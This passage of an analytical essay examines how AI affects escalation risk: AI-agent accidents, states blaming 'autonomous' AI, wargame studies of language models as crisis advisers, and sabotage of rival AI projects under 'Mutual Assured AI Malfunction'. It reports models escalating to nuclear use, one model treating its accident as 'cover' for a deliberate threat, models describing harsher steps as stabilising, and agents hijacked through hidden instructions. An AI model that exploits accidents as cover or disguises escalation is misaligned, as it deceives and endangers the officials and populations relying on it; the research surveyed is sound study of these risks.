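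These accidents drew attention from regulators. In December 2026, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, which had disclosed similar incidents. But private companies had caused the accidents in peacetime and then admitted them. A government might react very differently if a rival's military AI agent entered its air-defence network during a standoff, even by accident.

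### "The system acted on its own"

The accidents also make a new excuse more believable. A government whose AI agent damages a foreign power grid could admit that the agent was its own but say that nobody ordered the attack. Tracing the code and servers to that country could refute an ordinary denial of responsibility, but it would not show that anyone intended the damage.

Nobody has tested whether blaming the AI calms the victim. Bloch and McManus estimated that an ordinary denial works mainly by creating doubt about the culprit, and less by reducing insult or concern for reputation. A government that blames its AI has admitted which country was involved, so it would have to rely mainly on the two smaller effects. If those estimates carry over to this excuse, it should protect an attacker less well than a plausible denial. It may still be useful when the evidence is too strong for such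 a denial.

If a state falsely claimed that its AI agents had acted alone, records of human approvals could sometimes disprove it. In the Chinese campaign, people approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. But the victim would rarely have access to such records, and a government might delete them or give its agents enough freedom that it never had to approve anything.

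A state that blamed its AI for an attack would sometimes be telling the truth. Lohn warns that governments may delegate decisions to AI for speed or scale, even when it makes more mistakes than people do. Attackers may also take control of another country's AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in data the agents read, so that country could be a victim too.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) built this problem into a simulated nuclear crisis in which AI models played both leaders. Occasionally, the program replaced a leader's chosen action with a more escalatory one. That leader knew about the accident, but its opponent saw only the action. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. Some models tried to exploit their accidents. One wrote that its accident "may actually provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat. A victim would therefore have reason to be suspicious even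 of a genuine accident, although human leaders might be quicker to apologise for one.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, including Schneider, 2024) describes a wargame in which human players faced a related problem. Working in 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised the US president during a crisis near Taiwan. Many small Chinese militia boats had approached an American aircraft carrier and its escorts, which had a new AI weapon.

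The game had two moves:

1. Teams recommended a response to the crisis and rules for using the weapon. The researchers randomly told them that its accuracy was high or low, and that its crew had a high or low level of training.
2. The president used the weapon whatever the team had advised, and it misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. Teams then planned for a China that wanted either to escalate or to maintain the status quo.

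China's attitude affected what teams recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. This suggests that players cared more about the enemy's intentions than about the quality of their own AI. The evidence is weaker than the number of experts implies, because teammates decided together. With about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the game could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a 40-percentage-point difference in how often teams chose an action.

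The game also provides little evidence about attacks without visible destruction, because the weapon caused casualties at sea and everyone knew whose it was. The players represented the country that owned the weapon, so the game didn't measure how angry the victim would be. Researchers could test the new excuse directly by putting players on the Chinese side, then telling half the teams that the weapon had malfunctioned and the other half that an American officer had ordered the attack.

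### More operations, more chances

Even if most AI-enabled operations provoke only a mild response, there may be so many that one eventually provokes a forceful response. An operation might do more damage than intended, spread to the wrong country or reach the victim when it expects war. Lohn argues that AI could raise the total risk this way even if it made each attack safer by better predicting the victim's reaction.

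If each of n operations has an independent chance p of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each operation independently had a 0.1% chance of provoking a forceful response (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such response would be about 10% over 100 operations and about 86% over 2,000. To keep the total risk at 10% over 2,000 operations, attackers would have to make each operation about one-twentieth as likely to provoke one.

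Lohn also gives a reason for optimism, which is that AI makes it easier to hack back too, so a victim may be more likely to keep its retaliation within cyberspace. Victims that now lack a usable cyber weapon would have one, and some would choose it over an air strike. This would lower p, but perhaps not by enough. If it halved p, 2,000 operations would still have a 63% chance of crossing the threshold at least once. Each cyber retaliation would also be an operation with its own risk.

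The calculation depends on the operations being independent, which is doubtful. Victims remember earlier attacks. According to Lohn, a government may tolerate isolated attacks but decide that repeated ones are unacceptable, or society may become numb to them. Political tension also raises the risk of every operation at once. And if an attacker runs 500 copies of one AI model, all of them may make the same misjudgment. For example, they could mistake hospital networks for military ones in several cities on the same night.

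The table shows how much the answer depends on these links. All the numbers are invented.

| Assumption | Risk from 100 operations | Risk from 2,000 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each operation has an independent 0.1% risk | 10% | 86% |
| The victim gets used to hacking, so the risk falls to 0.01% after the first 100 | 10% | 25% |
| The victim loses patience, so the risk rises to 0.2% after the first 100 | 10% | 98% |
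| Each operation has a 1% risk in a crisis and none otherwise, and there is a 10% chance of a crisis | 6% | 10% |

In the last row, the average risk per operation is still 0.1%, but the total risk from 2,000 operations is only 10%, because no operation can cross the threshold without a crisis. If a crisis occurs, at least one operation is almost certain to cross it. A government could run thousands of operations in calm years, conclude that they were safe, and continue them during a crisis.

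The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset is consistent with any risk per operation from zero to about 0.7%, so we can't tell from past operations which row is right. The dataset also ends in 2020, before AI could run an attack, so even a precise estimate might not apply to the next 2,000 operations.

The volume argument therefore gives good reason to think that more operations would probably raise the risk, but not to think that the increase would be large or small. To run more operations without more danger, a state would have to pause them when a crisis begins, which would be harder with AI agents that work without regular contact with their commanders.

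### Does restraint survive when language models advise?

So far, people have decided how to respond to attacks. Governments are now exploring the use of language models (AI systems that generate text) to advise officials on military and foreign policy. If the models' advice is more aggressive than the officials' own judgment, an attack that officials would otherwise have tolerated might provoke a forceful response.

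*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models acted as national decision-makers in simulations involving cyberattacks and invasions. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 newer models in 2025, according to the same paper.

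Lamparth and colleagues also had three versions of ChatGPT play their Taiwan wargame. The models and the experts chose about half of the 21 possible actions equally often, but the two newer versions were more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. The models also represented disagreement poorly. Their choices didn't change significantly when Lamparth and colleagues told them to simulate a team of pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths". A model could therefore badly mislead officials who use it to imagine how a hawkish rival would react.

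Those models are now obsolete, but Payne got more alarming results in 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated crises between two nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

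GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all of them. When it faced defeat by a fixed turn, it escalated sharply and won 75% of those games. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the change. Still, a model that gives cautious advice about a hack when there is no deadline might give very different advice if told that the government had an hour to decide.

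The models also placed firebreaks differently from human leaders. They recognised the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as significant but took it anyway. They seldom crossed the line between limited nuclear use and all-out nuclear war. We therefore can't assume that an AI adviser would share many officials' reluctance to respond to cyberattacks with military force.

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models across 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of the answers about escalation, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

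The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Payne measured nuclear use per game and Jensen and colleagues measured it per answer. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. In the Jensen study, the model that chose nuclear use most often did so in 1.9% of its answers. At that rate, 31 independent decisions would lead to nuclear use in about 45% of games. The volume argument therefore applies to advice as well as attacks.

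The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of Payne's games. The two sides competed for territory, and every game ended with a winner and a loser. Some leaders' prompts also described the opportunity as one that might not come again. In the other study, each scenario ended after one answer, so the models never had to react to an opponent's next move.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with students in four exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round, and in 16% to 33% in the second. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, but the students escalated too, so this doesn't show that the models were unusually aggressive. Because agreement fell between rounds, a one-round test may overstate how closely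 a model would match a human adviser in a long crisis.

The models mostly justified their choices as promoting stability and cooperation and reducing risk, even as the choices became more severe. An official who read only the explanation might not notice that the model was recommending a more forceful step than before, though Solopova and colleagues didn't test how people respond to such explanations.

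We can't tell from these studies whether models are more lenient towards attacks without visible destruction, because none of the 2026 simulations compared a hack with a bombing that did the same damage. Jensen and colleagues gave models five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using it, threatening nuclear force, and using it. Hacking back wasn't an option, so the study can't show whether models treat cyber operations as a way to respond without escalating further. Researchers could easily fill this gap by giving models the scenarios from the earlier survey experiments, though the results would show how models respond, not how the leaders who consult them would.

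The advice also depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as the language a model reasons in. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) presents nine models with the same crisis and varies only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Two allies that consulted the same model about the same attack in different languages could get opposite advice.

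The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when the prompt named North Korea, compared with about 10% for the United States. The difference may partly reflect real nuclear policy, but it also means that a model tested only on American decisions could seem more restrained than it would be when advising another government.

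Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment doesn't prevent a model from influencing the people who decide, and it doesn't cover the choice between a cyber reply and an air strike. Officials may also ignore advice they dislike. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about escalation five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, they recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who already wanted a forceful response could keep asking until the model recommended one.

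## Could a state sabotage a rival's AI project without provoking war?

Most AI-enabled operations do little to change the balance of power, but sabotaging a rival's most advanced AI project could change it a great deal without visible destruction. If a saboteur secretly spoiled a training run, the long computation in which an AI model learns from data, the owner might lose months in a race that both governments consider decisive. Such a loss should provoke a forceful response on the effects-based view, but a mild one on the means-based view because the attacker used only code. The evidence so far consists mainly of arguments, games and mathematical models.

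### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that a state that alone had superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks) could develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear forces. No rival would trust a promise not to use them, so states would sabotage any project that seemed close to success. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because the victim could destroy them in return.

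The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, also consider it a likely way for humans to lose control of AI, which would alarm even the developer's allies. The possible measures get steadily more forceful:

1. Spy on the project.
2. Secretly degrade its training runs.
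3. Openly attack its computers with code.
4. Strike its data centres with missiles or other physical weapons.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to discourage states from racing for dominance in AI, because AI projects are easy to damage. Advanced data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories also have weak security, and fixing it would slow their research. States could make this deterrence more stable by discussing limits, inspecting one another's data centres and not protecting their own too heavily.

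MAIM relies on attacking early instead of retaliating, so Hendrycks and Khoja say it can work even if nobody identifies the saboteur. But it depends on how the victim responds. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks the argument into steps, one of which is that the United States would back down rather than risk a third world war. If the United States would fight instead, China might not dare to carry out the sabotage.

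Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Few governments would agree today. The legal test described earlier compares an operation's effects with those of a military attack, and training a model has no such effects on another country. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger, but until then the victim will probably regard the saboteur as the aggressor.

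### Knowing when to strike

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could agree on what should trigger sabotage, because AI improves in many small steps. A nuclear launch is a single unmistakable event, but a rival might approach superintelligence without taking any one step that seemed to justify war.

David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that waiting for a rival to fully automate AI research before acting would be dangerously late. A company could quickly switch AI systems from ordinary programming to designing their successors. Even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies would find it harder.

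Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would be long enough to act. They also think vague limits can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring nuclear retaliation, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. The example also weakens the case for MAIM, since a threat that protects a power grid could protect a data centre too. Wildeford and Delaney make a similar point about the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

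Jason Ross Arnold warns in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a state with poor intelligence could also miss a breakthrough, or mistake normal research for a threat and launch needless sabotage. In MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections. The MIRI essay objects that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, but that would bring it closer to war.

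Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They are right, but a standing threat of attack could make mistakes more likely to start a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a warning he and two RAND colleagues gave in an earlier essay that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

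### What happens when code only delays the project?

Developers monitor a model closely during training, so they may notice tampering and restart from the last good copy. Malware that destroys hardware might reach only part of it before operators cut the power. According to the MIRI essay, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected.

If a cyberattack only slows the rival's project, the attacker has to settle for that delay or use more force. Using more force could start a war even if the victim had tolerated the original sabotage.

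The Stuxnet worm shows how this pressure can arise. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) cites reports that President Bush wanted something between air strikes and doing nothing. President Obama feared that if the cyber operation failed, Israel might bomb Iran and start a regional war. Israel and the United States did bomb Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, about 15 years after Stuxnet was discovered. Stuxnet evidently hadn't removed the motive for air strikes, but we can't treat the bombing as a direct result of its limits, because a nuclear agreement was reached and collapsed in between. A saboteur who believed that a rival was months from superintelligence would feel more pressure to act quickly.

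Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can help without stopping a project, by pushing a rival towards safer methods or making it spend money on protection. They add that a rival that ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions, and other states could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". But the next step in MAIM after failed cyberattacks is a physical strike, so states would still face pressure to use missiles.

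Mazarr doubts that missiles would work either, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress how exposed the largest data centres are, so they and Mazarr disagree partly about how many sites a saboteur would have to destroy.

The other part is about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, in which case no single advance would be worth a war. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and harden their data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the AI industry more resilient. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. Hardening might convince a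 rival that sabotage is pointless. But if the rival still thought its survival was at stake, it might use missiles without trying malware first.

### A model of hidden sabotage

Sabotage can also work by making the target lose confidence in its own project. Vićić and colleagues built a mathematical model of this, with Stuxnet as the main example. The model covers any project whose success is uncertain, though they don't apply it to AI.

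State A wants state B to abandon a project. A is either good at hacking, so an attack is cheap, or bad at it, so an attack costs too much. B doesn't know which. B also doesn't know its project's true chance of success, b, and sees only a signal of it, θ, such as a series of test results. The game then has three steps:

1. A decides whether to launch a hidden attack and whether to threaten sanctions.
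2. B sees the threat and the signal, but not the attack. Without an attack, the signal equals b. An attack divides it by 1 + γ, so if γ is 1, the project looks half as promising as it is.
3. B gives up or continues. If it continues, it suffers any threatened sanctions, which cost it S, and gains V if the project succeeds.

The interesting case is the one in which both kinds of A threaten sanctions but only the skilled kind attacks. Let p be B's belief that A is unskilled. After a poor signal, B estimates its chance of success as

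pθ + (1 − p)(1 + γ)θ,

and gives up if V times this estimate is less than S. B allows for possible sabotage but isn't sure of it, so after a real attack it underestimates its chances.

The table shows the highest true chance of success at which B would give up. In this invented example, sanctions cost 30% of the project's value and an attack halves the signal. If hidden attacks were impossible, B would give up at a chance of 30% or below.

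| B's belief that A is unskilled (p) | B gives up after an attack at | B gives up without an attack at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 50% or below | 25% or below |
| 50% | 40% or below | 20% or below |
| 20% | 33% or below | 17% or below |
| Almost 0% | 30% or below | 15% or below |

Hidden sabotage therefore works best against a target that doesn't expect it. In the last row, A gains nothing from its ability to attack, but it can't safely stop attacking. If it did, B would assume that even accurate test results were too pessimistic, so B would be harder to discourage. An unskilled A also does worse than it would in a world without hacking, because B suspects it of sabotage it can't carry out.

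The formula doesn't account for the fact that a poor signal is itself evidence of an attack. If every true chance of success were equally likely beforehand, including this evidence would lower the 50% in the top row to 45%. The attack would still help A, but slightly less.

Coercion also fails if B has nothing to gain by quitting, so the sanctions, or some other cost, have to end when the project does. It usually fails, too, if the prize is worth far more than the sanctions cost. Suppose sanctions cost only 1% of what B expects from superintelligence. With p at 80%, an attack that halves the signal raises the point at which B gives up from 1% to less than 2%. Even an extremely strong distortion couldn't raise it above 5%. Vićić and colleagues are more hopeful about valuable projects, because destroying a target's confidence may work where raising its costs has failed. But their formula suggests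 this would be difficult if leaders considered the prize decisive.

The model also points to a conflict in MAIM between threatening sabotage and hiding it. A state that openly threatens sabotage leads its rivals to expect it, so they are less likely to blame their own engineers for failures. Sabotage could still delay them through the real damage it does, an effect the model leaves out. But a hidden attack that looks like bad luck can't warn a rival that it has crossed a limit.

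Real cases fit the model loosely. During Stuxnet, Iran fired nuclear scientists and became more willing to negotiate, though it may have had other reasons. Later, with the operation public, Iran was quick to suspect sabotage when Natanz had a fire in 2020 and a blackout in 2021. After the blackout, its foreign minister promised more advanced centrifuges. North Korea's leader reportedly ordered an investigation into possible American sabotage after failed missile tests, but celebrated the country's missile scientists instead of dismissing them. Experts disagree about whether the United States sabotaged the missiles.

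This model doesn't predict whether the victim, B, would retaliate, because B can only quit or continue. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses a different model, in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches human abilities. In the simplest version, cooperation would give the two countries the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage because each does better that way no matter what the other does. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Dangers that threaten both countries, such as losing control of AI, could make cooperation possible. These results depend on the payoffs Root assigned.

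### What have games tested?

The closest evidence on how victims react comes from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. According to the MIRI essay, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slowed but neither stopped, and the rivalry settled into a stable pattern. This suggests that governments might tolerate such sabotage. But Abecassis calls the sample limited, and nobody randomly varied the attacks to test which ones players would tolerate.

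Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president. They learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months, and later that an American company claimed to have achieved it. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action. The scenario didn't include an attack on an American project, so it doesn't show how they would have responded to one.

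### From hacked trains and lost drones to data centres

The experiments described earlier suggest that a victim might respond mildly to hidden, non-lethal sabotage. Applying their findings to an AI project takes some guesswork, as the table shows.

| What researchers found | What it might mean for AI sabotage | Why it might not apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People wanted less retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack when victims only lost money | A spoiled training run would draw a mild response | The thieves took tens of millions of dollars, not a decisive technology |
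| Support for retaliation fell when people doubted who had attacked | Hidden sabotage might go unpunished | Few states would have the skill and motive, and people demand less proof against a rival |
| Americans thought billions of dollars in losses deserved about as much retaliation as several deaths | Ruining a data centre could provoke a serious response even if nobody died | The survey asked about hypothetical cyberattacks, not the loss of a national AI project |
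| Officers responded more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft whose pilot survived | A missile strike on a staffed data centre would provoke more anger than malware, even if everyone escaped | The aircraft weren't on home soil, so the response to a data centre strike could be harsher still |

Participants in these experiments were never told that an attack could deprive their country of a decisive technology. A saboteur would also be most tempted to act when the rival seemed close to success. That moment could easily fall during an acute crisis, when Healey and Jervis expect hacking to be most dangerous.

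High stakes could also restrain the victim. A government that still expected to win the race might repair the damage and carry on, because a war would put its data centres at risk. But if it thought the delay would let its rival overtake it, it would have strong reason to attack the rival's project in return. Researchers could test this in a wargame by telling every team that sabotage had ruined the same training run, while randomly varying how far behind the rival was.
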